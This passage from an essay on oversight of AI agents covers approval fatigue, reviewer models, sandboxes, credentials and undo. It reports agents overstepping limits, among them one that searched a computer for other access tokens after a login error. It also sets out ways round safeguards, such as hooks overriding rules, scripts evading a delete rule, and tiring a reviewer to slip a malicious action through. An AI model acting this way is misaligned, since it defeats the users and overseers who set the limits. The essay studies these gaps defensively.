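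Adaptive cruise control is more like an agent safeguard, because the driver sets a speed and a time gap in advance and the car slows down to keep that gap behind the vehicle in front. Vrolix describes a simulator study in which Nilsson had drivers approach a stationary queue, which the system could not detect. Drivers using the system braked too late and hit the queue more often than drivers without it, although they had been told about its limitations. In another simulator study, by Stanton and colleagues, 4 of 12 drivers hit the car ahead when the system failed. Neither study compared drivers who chose their own gap with drivers who used someone else's setting.

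Risk compensation is far from universal. Millest, Saeed and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on whether masks made people less careful in other ways and found no consistent evidence either way (*Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours*, 2024). In 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, people kept less distance when someone else wore a mask, but in 5 of 6 field experiments they kept the same distance or more. This difference is a reason for caution about Yan's experiment, where the decisions also had no real consequences.

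One laboratory experiment in the review took a baseline measurement of how far apart people stood when masks were not involved. People kept about that distance from someone with a mask and moved further away from someone without one. Comparing only the masked and unmasked conditions would have made this look like risk compensation. Yan's comparison has the same weakness because it has no group without a safeguard to show people's usual level of caution.

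Even when people compensate, they may not use up all of the added protection. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* distinguishes risk compensation from risk homeostasis and concludes that the compensation was "at best partial". The effect can also be limited to certain people. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) covers 2.6 million cars in Israel. Models with systems that warn of a lane departure, a collision ahead or a nearby pedestrian had roughly 11% to 14% more speeding tickets. When the researchers adjusted for each model's parking tickets, the association appeared only among models whose drivers were prone to violations. The study compared car models, not individual drivers, so people who buy these cars may drive faster anyway. Still, an average for all agent users could similarly hide a large effect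 in a minority.

Bicycle helmets produce mixed results too. Vertlib and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found limited evidence of any negative effect. But in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) told participants that they were wearing an eye tracker, mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. Those with the helmet took more risks in a laboratory task, even though the task involved no physical danger. If that holds more generally, a rule about deleting email might make a user less careful about what the agent forwards or buys. That is a lot to conclude from one experiment, but it would be easy to test with agents.

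### When relaxing leaves a user worse off

Checking less after adding a safeguard isn't necessarily a mistake. Vrolix notes that drivers who use some of their added safety to go faster may be acting rationally. The same may be true of an agent user who spends the saved time on other work. The user is worse off only if they give up more protection than they gained.

Suppose that a user's own checking would catch a share *c* of an agent's harmful actions, and that a safeguard stops a share *s* of them. Without the safeguard, 1 – *c* of the harmful actions get through. If the user adds the safeguard and stops checking completely, 1 – *s* get through. The user is then worse off if

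*s < c.*

An enforced rule stops nearly every instance of an action it covers, so *s* is close to 1 and the user can stop checking for that action. A written instruction protects much less consistently. In Chen's experiment, it prevented every violation before compaction. After compaction, the violation rate was 30%, compared with 47% without any instruction, so the instruction prevented only about 36% of violations.

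If a user adds the instruction and stops checking, no violations get through at first, but the rate rises to 30% once the agent has compacted its history. That is worse than the 23.5% that would get through without the instruction if the user caught half of all violations by checking. It is still better than the roughly 41% that would get through if the user caught only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused.

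People who are good at checking therefore have the most to lose from checking less closely. This is especially true of experts with domain skill, which has the best evidence of helping people catch mistakes. They would do best to add the instruction and keep checking, which would let through only 15% in this example. These figures are only illustrative, because they combine different tasks and assume that a user's checks catch violations equally well with or without the instruction.

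### The missing experiment

To find out whether setting rules makes experts watch less closely, a researcher would need to separate the effect of writing a rule from that of having one, and the effect of a written instruction from that of an enforced rule. One way is to randomly assign experts to five groups. Experts in two groups each write a rule for an agent, and experts in two others each receive one of those rules word for word. Within each pair of groups, the agent receives the rule as text in one group, and software enforces it in the other. The fifth group does the same task without a rule, which provides the baseline level of checking that Yan's experiment lacked. The researcher should say which kind of expertise the participants have, since a database administrator and an alignment researcher might respond differently.

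The agent does something the rule was meant to prevent, and the researcher records whether the participant notices. This planted violation has to be the same in every group, but an enforced rule would normally stop it, so the study uses a gap that real enforced rules have. For example, the rule might block the usual delete command, while the agent runs a routine-looking cleanup script that deletes the files. Participants see the same evidence on the screen in every group, although the agent has ignored an instruction in the groups with text and done something the rule failed to match in the groups with enforcement. The task would also have to make clear to everyone, including the group without a rule, that the files must stay.

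Detection alone would not show why people missed the violation. The researcher should also log which commands they opened and ask them beforehand, among other questions, which limits the software enforces and how often they expect the agent to break a rule. Some participants should face the violation in their first session and others after several weeks of clean runs. The four accounts predict different patterns:

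| Account | People who write the rule or receive it | Text or enforced rule | First session or weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention lapses | No difference | No difference if both have a clean record | Detection falls over time in all groups |
| Illusion of control | Writers detect less | Writers detect less with both | The gap is there from the start |
| Misleading interface | No difference | No difference among people who think text is enforced | Little change unless the display changes |
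| Sensible delegation | Little difference | People check more when the rule is only text | Checking falls mostly for low-stakes actions |

More than one account could be right. For instance, if writers did worse from the start and everyone declined over the following weeks, that would support both the illusion account and the attention account.

The experiment would need far more people than Yan's. Each participant can provide only one clean result, because people who notice a failure start checking again. For a comparison between two groups, the approximate number of people needed in each is

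*n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 – p₁) + p₂(1 – p₂)] / (p₁ – p₂)²,*

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares who detect the violation. The factor 7.85 gives the study an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Yan's approval group blocked about 60% of overreach, which is a plausible starting point for detection. If setting a rule lowered that to 45%, the formula gives 170 people per group, and a slightly more exact version gives 173. Five groups would take 865 experts, and testing separate participants in the first session and weeks later would double that. With 35 people per group, a study of this kind would find the same fall only about a quarter of the time.

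Even 173 people per group could be too few. If experts detected violations only as often as Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, the same proportional fall would be from 13.6% to 10.2%, and finding it would take about 1,400 people per group. Testing whether writing a rule matters more for text than for enforced rules would also take a large sample. To find a 15-point difference between the two effects, at detection rates near 50%, a study would need about 340 people in each of the four groups with a rule.

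A company that makes agents could run a simpler version of this experiment with its existing users. It could offer a ready-made safety rule to a randomly chosen half and invite the other half to write their own, then compare how often each group opens the agent's commands or interrupts it. Ordinary logs would show whether the people who wrote their own rules checked on the agent less often, though not how many violations either group missed.

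## Which permission designs match trust to protection?

Developers have to choose permission designs without waiting for such an experiment. A good design stops the actions a user would object to, takes little of the user's attention, and gives the user an accurate idea of how well protected they are. These aims conflict. Approval prompts, for example, let the user approve or reject each action, but they take so much attention that many people stop reading them.

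### Approval prompts and fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts. It uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention. The acceptance rate alone doesn't prove that users have stopped paying attention, since most commands are harmless. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) has more direct evidence, though from only 16 people. Three read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away. Using "Always Allow" this way is worse than carelessly approving one action, because it also removes later prompts for the same tool.

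Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled what fatigue does to safety. In this simulation, a guard gives each action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a human reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first *C* prompts. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each prompt, to a minimum of 20%. After *n* prompts it is

*r = max[0.2, 1 – 0.02 × max(0, n – C)].*

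Turan applied this to 125 agent actions, 83 of them dangerous. A guard that sends too few actions to the reviewer lets dangerous ones run without review, but sending too many tires the reviewer, who then approves dangerous ones.

| Prompts before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
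|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. Suppose the reviewer tires after 25 prompts and the guard sends 88% of routine actions for review. Fifty harmless actions then produce 44 prompts, so a malicious action that follows them is the 45th prompt, and the reviewer has a 40% chance of approving it. If the guard sends only 26%, the reviewer has seen 13 prompts by then and still catches it.

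No people took part in Turan's study, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire. The assumption is plausible, since Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on. But Turan's reviewer starts by stopping 100% of dangerous actions. If real users start nearer the testers' 17%, most dangerous actions will get through however few prompts they see, and improving the guard would help more than reducing reviewer fatigue.

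### Checkpoints and learned check-ins

Asking less often helps only if the agent asks at the right moments. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treated this as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people supervise agents. When the result was wrong, participants usually searched the steps for the first mistake, corrected it, and waited while the agent redid everything after it. Checking late makes the search and the repeated work longer, while checking often wastes time when nothing is wrong.

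Their model balances these costs. If the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the chance that its first mistake since the last check comes at step *m* is

*pᵐ⁻¹(1 – p).*

The model multiplies the time needed to find and redo each possible mistake by this chance, adds the time the check takes, and places checkpoints where the expected total is lowest.

In the main experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. The average task took 229 seconds with checkpoints and 265 seconds when people checked only at the end, a saving of 13.54%. Checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when the agent's mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when it came late. Each check was 38% shorter because people had fewer steps to look through. Most participants (81%) preferred the checkpoints.

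These results show that checkpoints can save attention, but Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether they stop more overreach. They model only time and assume that the agent can redo a bad step, which isn't true of a sent email. They suggest adding mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. Participants also had good reason to stay alert because six of their seven trials contained a mistake, whereas a user whose agent has worked well for weeks may approve a checkpoint without looking.

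The best moments to ask also differ between people, so another approach is to learn them from each user's decisions. The coding agent in *Hedwig* updates a small statistical model whenever the developer approves or denies an action. The model scores each proposed action on 13 features, such as the size of the change, its security sensitivity, and how often the developer has denied similar ones. Depending on the score, the agent goes ahead silently, goes ahead with a one-line summary, or stops to ask. The software enforces any firm limits the developer has set, whatever the score.

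The researchers tested this with invented developers and two small tasks containing 11 file changes. For a cautious developer, a model used as a judge rated 4 changes as needing a check-in. Hedwig checked in on 6, including all 4. Claude Code, with the same preferences in its instruction file, checked in on 2 and missed 2 that the file explicitly required it to raise. For a permissive developer, the judge rated no changes as needing a check-in, but Hedwig made 4 check-ins and Claude Code made none. Hedwig was safer for the cautious developer and more annoying for the permissive one, but 11 changes are too few to say by how much.

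A more basic problem with learning from approvals is that the agent can mistake inattention for trust. Hedwig infers that a developer wants fewer check-ins once they have approved at least 90% of actions. A typical Claude Code user, who accepts 93%, would meet that threshold. If many of those approvals come from fatigue, the agent will respond by asking even less. Hedwig reduces this risk somewhat by also recording how carefully developers review changes, and by letting them withdraw a learned preference for one part of a project.

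*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a platform for comparing permission designs and tests six of them in three scenarios with three simulated users. One design lets the agent turn a decision about one action into a broader rule. According to Yan, the simulations showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one. For example, a user who lets an agent email a colleague about lunch has not agreed to let it send that colleague a salary spreadsheet.

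Brigham and colleagues conclude that user input can considerably improve security and privacy, that AI help can make decisions less tiring, and that no design was best in every context. They simulated their users, so the results don't show how real people would respond to the suggested rules. Users need to be able to correct a bad generalization. Two of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed learn from a user's allow and deny decisions but offer no way to prevent or reverse what they learn. Yan proposes that after several similar approvals, the software should suggest a narrow rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient, and let the user confirm it.

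### Review by a second model

Interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan now start in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The agent can read files and edit those in the project without review, since version control can normally reverse the edits. A model reviews most other actions unless the user's own rules already allow them.

The reviewer works in two stages. A quick filter, tuned to block when in doubt, gives a yes or no. If the filter flags an action, the model reconsiders the same information with step-by-step reasoning. The reviewer doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong justification can't influence it.

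Anthropic tested both stages on real and artificial actions:

| Test | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreach missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send out private data missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more overreach through. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 9% to 30%. Those cases came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which the reviewer may be worse at catching. Yan cites independent testing in which automated reviewers missed some actions that exceeded the user's authority when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

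In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed code change, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the change's history. Vague requests therefore weaken this safeguard, even though the user may never think of them as permissions.

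The reviewer rarely interrupts the user. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The software involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If 10 of 10,000 actions were overreach, the published rates imply that the reviewer would stop about 8 of them, let 2 through and block about 40 harmless actions. The user might not hear about any of this, so a session without interruptions is poor evidence that nothing went wrong.

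Anthropic recommends auto mode to people who would otherwise turn permission prompts off, not as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. That seems right, but few people review carefully. Auto mode's reviewer stopped 83% of the overreach in its test, while Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. The tests used different actions, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a user who approves nearly everything would probably be safer with the reviewer.

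### Enforced rules, sandboxes and restricted credentials

An enforced standing rule with the value "never" needs no attention once the user has set it, while an "ask" rule still requires the user to make each decision. In Yan's experiment, setting rules led to fewer prompts but did not reliably reduce the total time participants spent on permissions, because writing the rules also took time. Rules would probably save more time over months of use, since a user writes each one only once.

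The strength of a rule depends on when the software checks it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software around the model, recommends applying "never" rules before the current mode, the reviewing model or any approval prompt. Its authors' own software does not yet do this. The guide also notes that a hook, a small program that runs automatically at a set point in the agent's work, may return "allow" and override a "never" rule. A skill with its own list of permitted tools may also get past one. In both cases the user would see the rule in the settings and reasonably think it was in force.

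Ordinary use rarely reveals whether a limit is enforced. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested coding agents behind a gate, a program that denied requests to forbidden parts of a test service. Agents tried to get through in 5 of 90 steps, and the gate stopped them every time. All five attempts came from OpenCode, an open-source agent, running a DeepSeek model. In one attempt, it sent seven forbidden requests, two with login information. Claude Code and Codex made no attempt in 60 steps, so their users would have seen no sign of the gate. By the 3/*n* rule, their rate of attempts could still be as high as 5%.

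A sandbox can stop actions that nobody foresaw, because it limits everything the agent can reach. It can also save the user's attention. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) notes that Claude Code's sandbox reduces the number of prompts by isolating commands from outside files and networks. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because the user has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation.

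This gives users a reason to switch the sandbox off, and some do it unknowingly. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* reports that in the tested products that have a fully permissive mode, that mode removes both the approval prompts and the sandbox. A user who only wanted fewer interruptions therefore also loses the sandbox, which had made it reasonable to skip the prompts. The guide describes a safer version that skips approval requests but keeps the sandbox and the firmest refusals.

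A restricted credential has similar strengths for remote services, where a sandbox helps little. Its limits also stay in force if the user changes the agent's mode, because the service enforces them.

### Undo and delayed actions

Another approach lets the agent act but makes its actions reversible. This suits users who prefer to review finished work, as many developers do. The practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed cared whether they could undo an action as well as whether they had allowed it.

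*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposes YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area and takes snapshots so the user can undo the changes. Undoing a change doesn't help if the agent has read a private file and passed on its contents, so YoloFS also lets users set a rule for each file or folder, including one that requires approval for any access and one that allows reading but requires approval for writing. It accepts rule changes and approvals only from the user, so the agent can't approve its own requests.

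The system in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) combines undo with approval. When an approver blocks a command, the software rolls back what the command did and gives the agent the reason. An approver can therefore judge a command by its effects, which would help when the prompt is uninformative, such as a request to run a setup script.

Yan proposes a short countdown for reversible actions. The agent would announce the action and go ahead unless the user cancelled in time, and the user could still undo it afterwards. This takes less attention than a prompt, but if the user is away, the agent continues instead of stopping as it would at an unanswered prompt.

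Undo protects users only if they notice the problem while they can still reverse it. A one-hour limit is little use to someone who checks their mailbox once a day. Yue noticed the deletions within minutes, so even a short undo period might have saved her email. It would help less if an agent deleted a few important messages along with hundreds of newsletters.

### One limit set in four ways

Suppose a user wants an agent to go through a large mailbox and suggest messages to delete. The user's limit is "Delete nothing until I confirm", and the agent eventually suggests 300 deletions. The user could set the limit in any of these forms:

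| Form of the limit | What can remove it | What the user must still notice | What work it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the chat | Compaction, or a later message that the model takes as approval | Any deletion, because no prompt appears | Nothing, unless the model complies |
| Instruction file | An edit to the file, or a conflicting instruction that the model follows instead | Any deletion, because no prompt appears | Nothing, unless the model complies |
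| "Ask" rule on the delete tool | A changed setting, a mode that skips prompts, or an "always allow" click | What each prompt would delete, and any deletion by another route | Every use of the delete tool until the user answers |
| Credential without delete rights | Wider rights on the account, or another login that the agent can use | Other logins within the agent's reach | All deletions, including those the user has confirmed |

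**The sentence in the chat** takes a few seconds to write and blocks no useful work. A cooperative agent will wait for confirmation and then delete the messages, which is exactly what the user wants. But the user has to watch for both the loss of the sentence and the model's failure to follow it. The agent may also treat a reply such as "looks good, keep going" as confirmation when the user meant only that the suggestions were useful.

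**The instruction file** mostly solves the first problem, because the software can reload the text after compaction. The second problem remains, so the user still needs to check for unauthorized deletions. They also need to protect the file if the agent can edit it.

**The "ask" rule** makes the software wait, which the first two forms cannot do. If each deletion needs a prompt and the user spends five seconds on each, 300 deletions take 25 minutes. Many users will stop reading the prompts or click "always allow", which removes the limit completely. A tool that deletes 20 messages at a time would need only 15 prompts, but the user would have to check 20 messages in each. The agent also can't finish the job overnight, because it will stop at the first deletion.

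The rule may not cover every way to delete mail. An agent with command-line access could write a script that contacts the mail server directly, or create a filter that deletes new messages as they arrive. The user would need more rules to cover those routes.

**The restricted credential** covers all of them as long as the agent uses that login, because the mail server refuses the deletion. The refusal also produces an error, which is much easier to notice than a missing sentence. But the agent could still get around the limit with another login. Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error and, without asking, began searching the computer's settings for other access tokens. A login that can't erase messages permanently might also still be able to move them to the trash, so the user should check what the mail service counts as deletion.

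This form changes the meaning of the limit, because the agent can't delete anything even after the user confirms. The user must delete the messages or briefly give the agent a more powerful login. One practical solution is to let the agent only label messages. The user can then look through the 300 labelled messages in one list and delete them together. At two seconds a message, the review takes 10 minutes.

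A user can combine these forms. The instruction is still useful alongside the credential because an agent that follows it won't waste time on deletions that will fail, but only the credential makes it safe for the user to stop watching.

### Changes to the interface

Each of the four accounts points to different improvements. If users mistake written instructions for enforced limits, the most direct remedy is **a label on each rule** showing whether it is enforced. In *Hedwig*, when a developer types a rule, the agent shows whether it will treat the rule as a hard constraint or as guidance, and asks for confirmation. In the demonstration, a ban on writing to the production settings became a constraint, while a request to reuse existing code became guidance. A summary at the end of each session also separates check-ins required by the software from those the model initiated. The published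 test counted check-ins for invented developers, so it did not measure whether these labels changed how closely people watched the agent.

Software can also enforce the limits users write, as users assume it does. Participants in *Options, Not Clicks* typed constraints such as never sending a tax form to others, and the software enforced them while a real agent worked. Three attempts failed, all by two participants whose constraints were too vague for the software to interpret, such as "don't touch my photos". A labelling system therefore needs to tell users when it cannot enforce what they typed.

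The interface account also supports giving users **a view of the rules now in force**. *AC4A* (2026) describes a working dashboard where users can see and remove an agent's permissions, with a log of which permission allowed or blocked each access. Removing a permission does not always end the access, because a broader one may still cover it. For example, an agent that loses permission to read October's calendar can still read it if it has permission for the whole year. The view should therefore show both the rules and what the agent can actually do.

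AC4A's dashboard covers enforced permissions, but Yue needed to know whether a written instruction was still in the model's context. Wang and colleagues preserved instructions in a separate list, which could provide this information if the software also showed it to the user, though that is only a proposal. Users might stop checking the list, so an alert when an instruction disappears would probably work better.

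If writing a rule makes people feel more in control than they are, they need to see what the rule leaves undecided. Yan proposes **a preview of what "ask" will return**, with examples of actions that would prompt the user and an estimate of how often. The idea came after the experiment, and Yan did not test it. In the mailbox example, a user who saw an estimate of 300 prompts might choose the labelling approach instead. The preview would be less accurate for a new kind of task, where the software has little basis for an estimate.

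The attention account suggests **planted test violations**. The software would occasionally show users a prompt for a dangerous action that it would not carry out, then tell them if they had approved it. The training experiment by Bahner and colleagues supports this idea, but the benefit did not extend to a different kind of failure, so the tests would need to cover several kinds. Anthropic planted dangerous commands among its paid testers' prompts, but it did so to measure how many the testers refused, not to train them.

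Planted violations could make users assume that every alarming prompt is a test. If a real dangerous prompt appeared once in 10,000 prompts and a planted one once in 200, users would see 50 planted prompts for each real one. This matters less than it might seem, because users should refuse both. The tests would still take some attention, and too many would add to the fatigue they are meant to reduce.

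The sensible delegation account depends on **a stop control that works outside the chat**, because users can reasonably leave an agent alone only if they can intervene when it matters. A control in the surrounding software, such as Claude Code's Escape key, works without waiting for the model to read a message. Yue was away from her computer, so she would have needed one on her phone. The argument for this control is based on her experience and how agents process messages, not on an experiment comparing stop controls.

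Withdrawing the agent's access is a second way to stop it, since an agent without a valid login can't delete mail even if its process keeps running. But Michael and Roesner found that only 6 of the 21 proposals they reviewed clearly let users change or revoke permissions later, and 2 of those 6 allowed it only between sessions. Users can test a product's stop control by starting a long, harmless task and trying to end it from wherever they expect to be when the agent is running.
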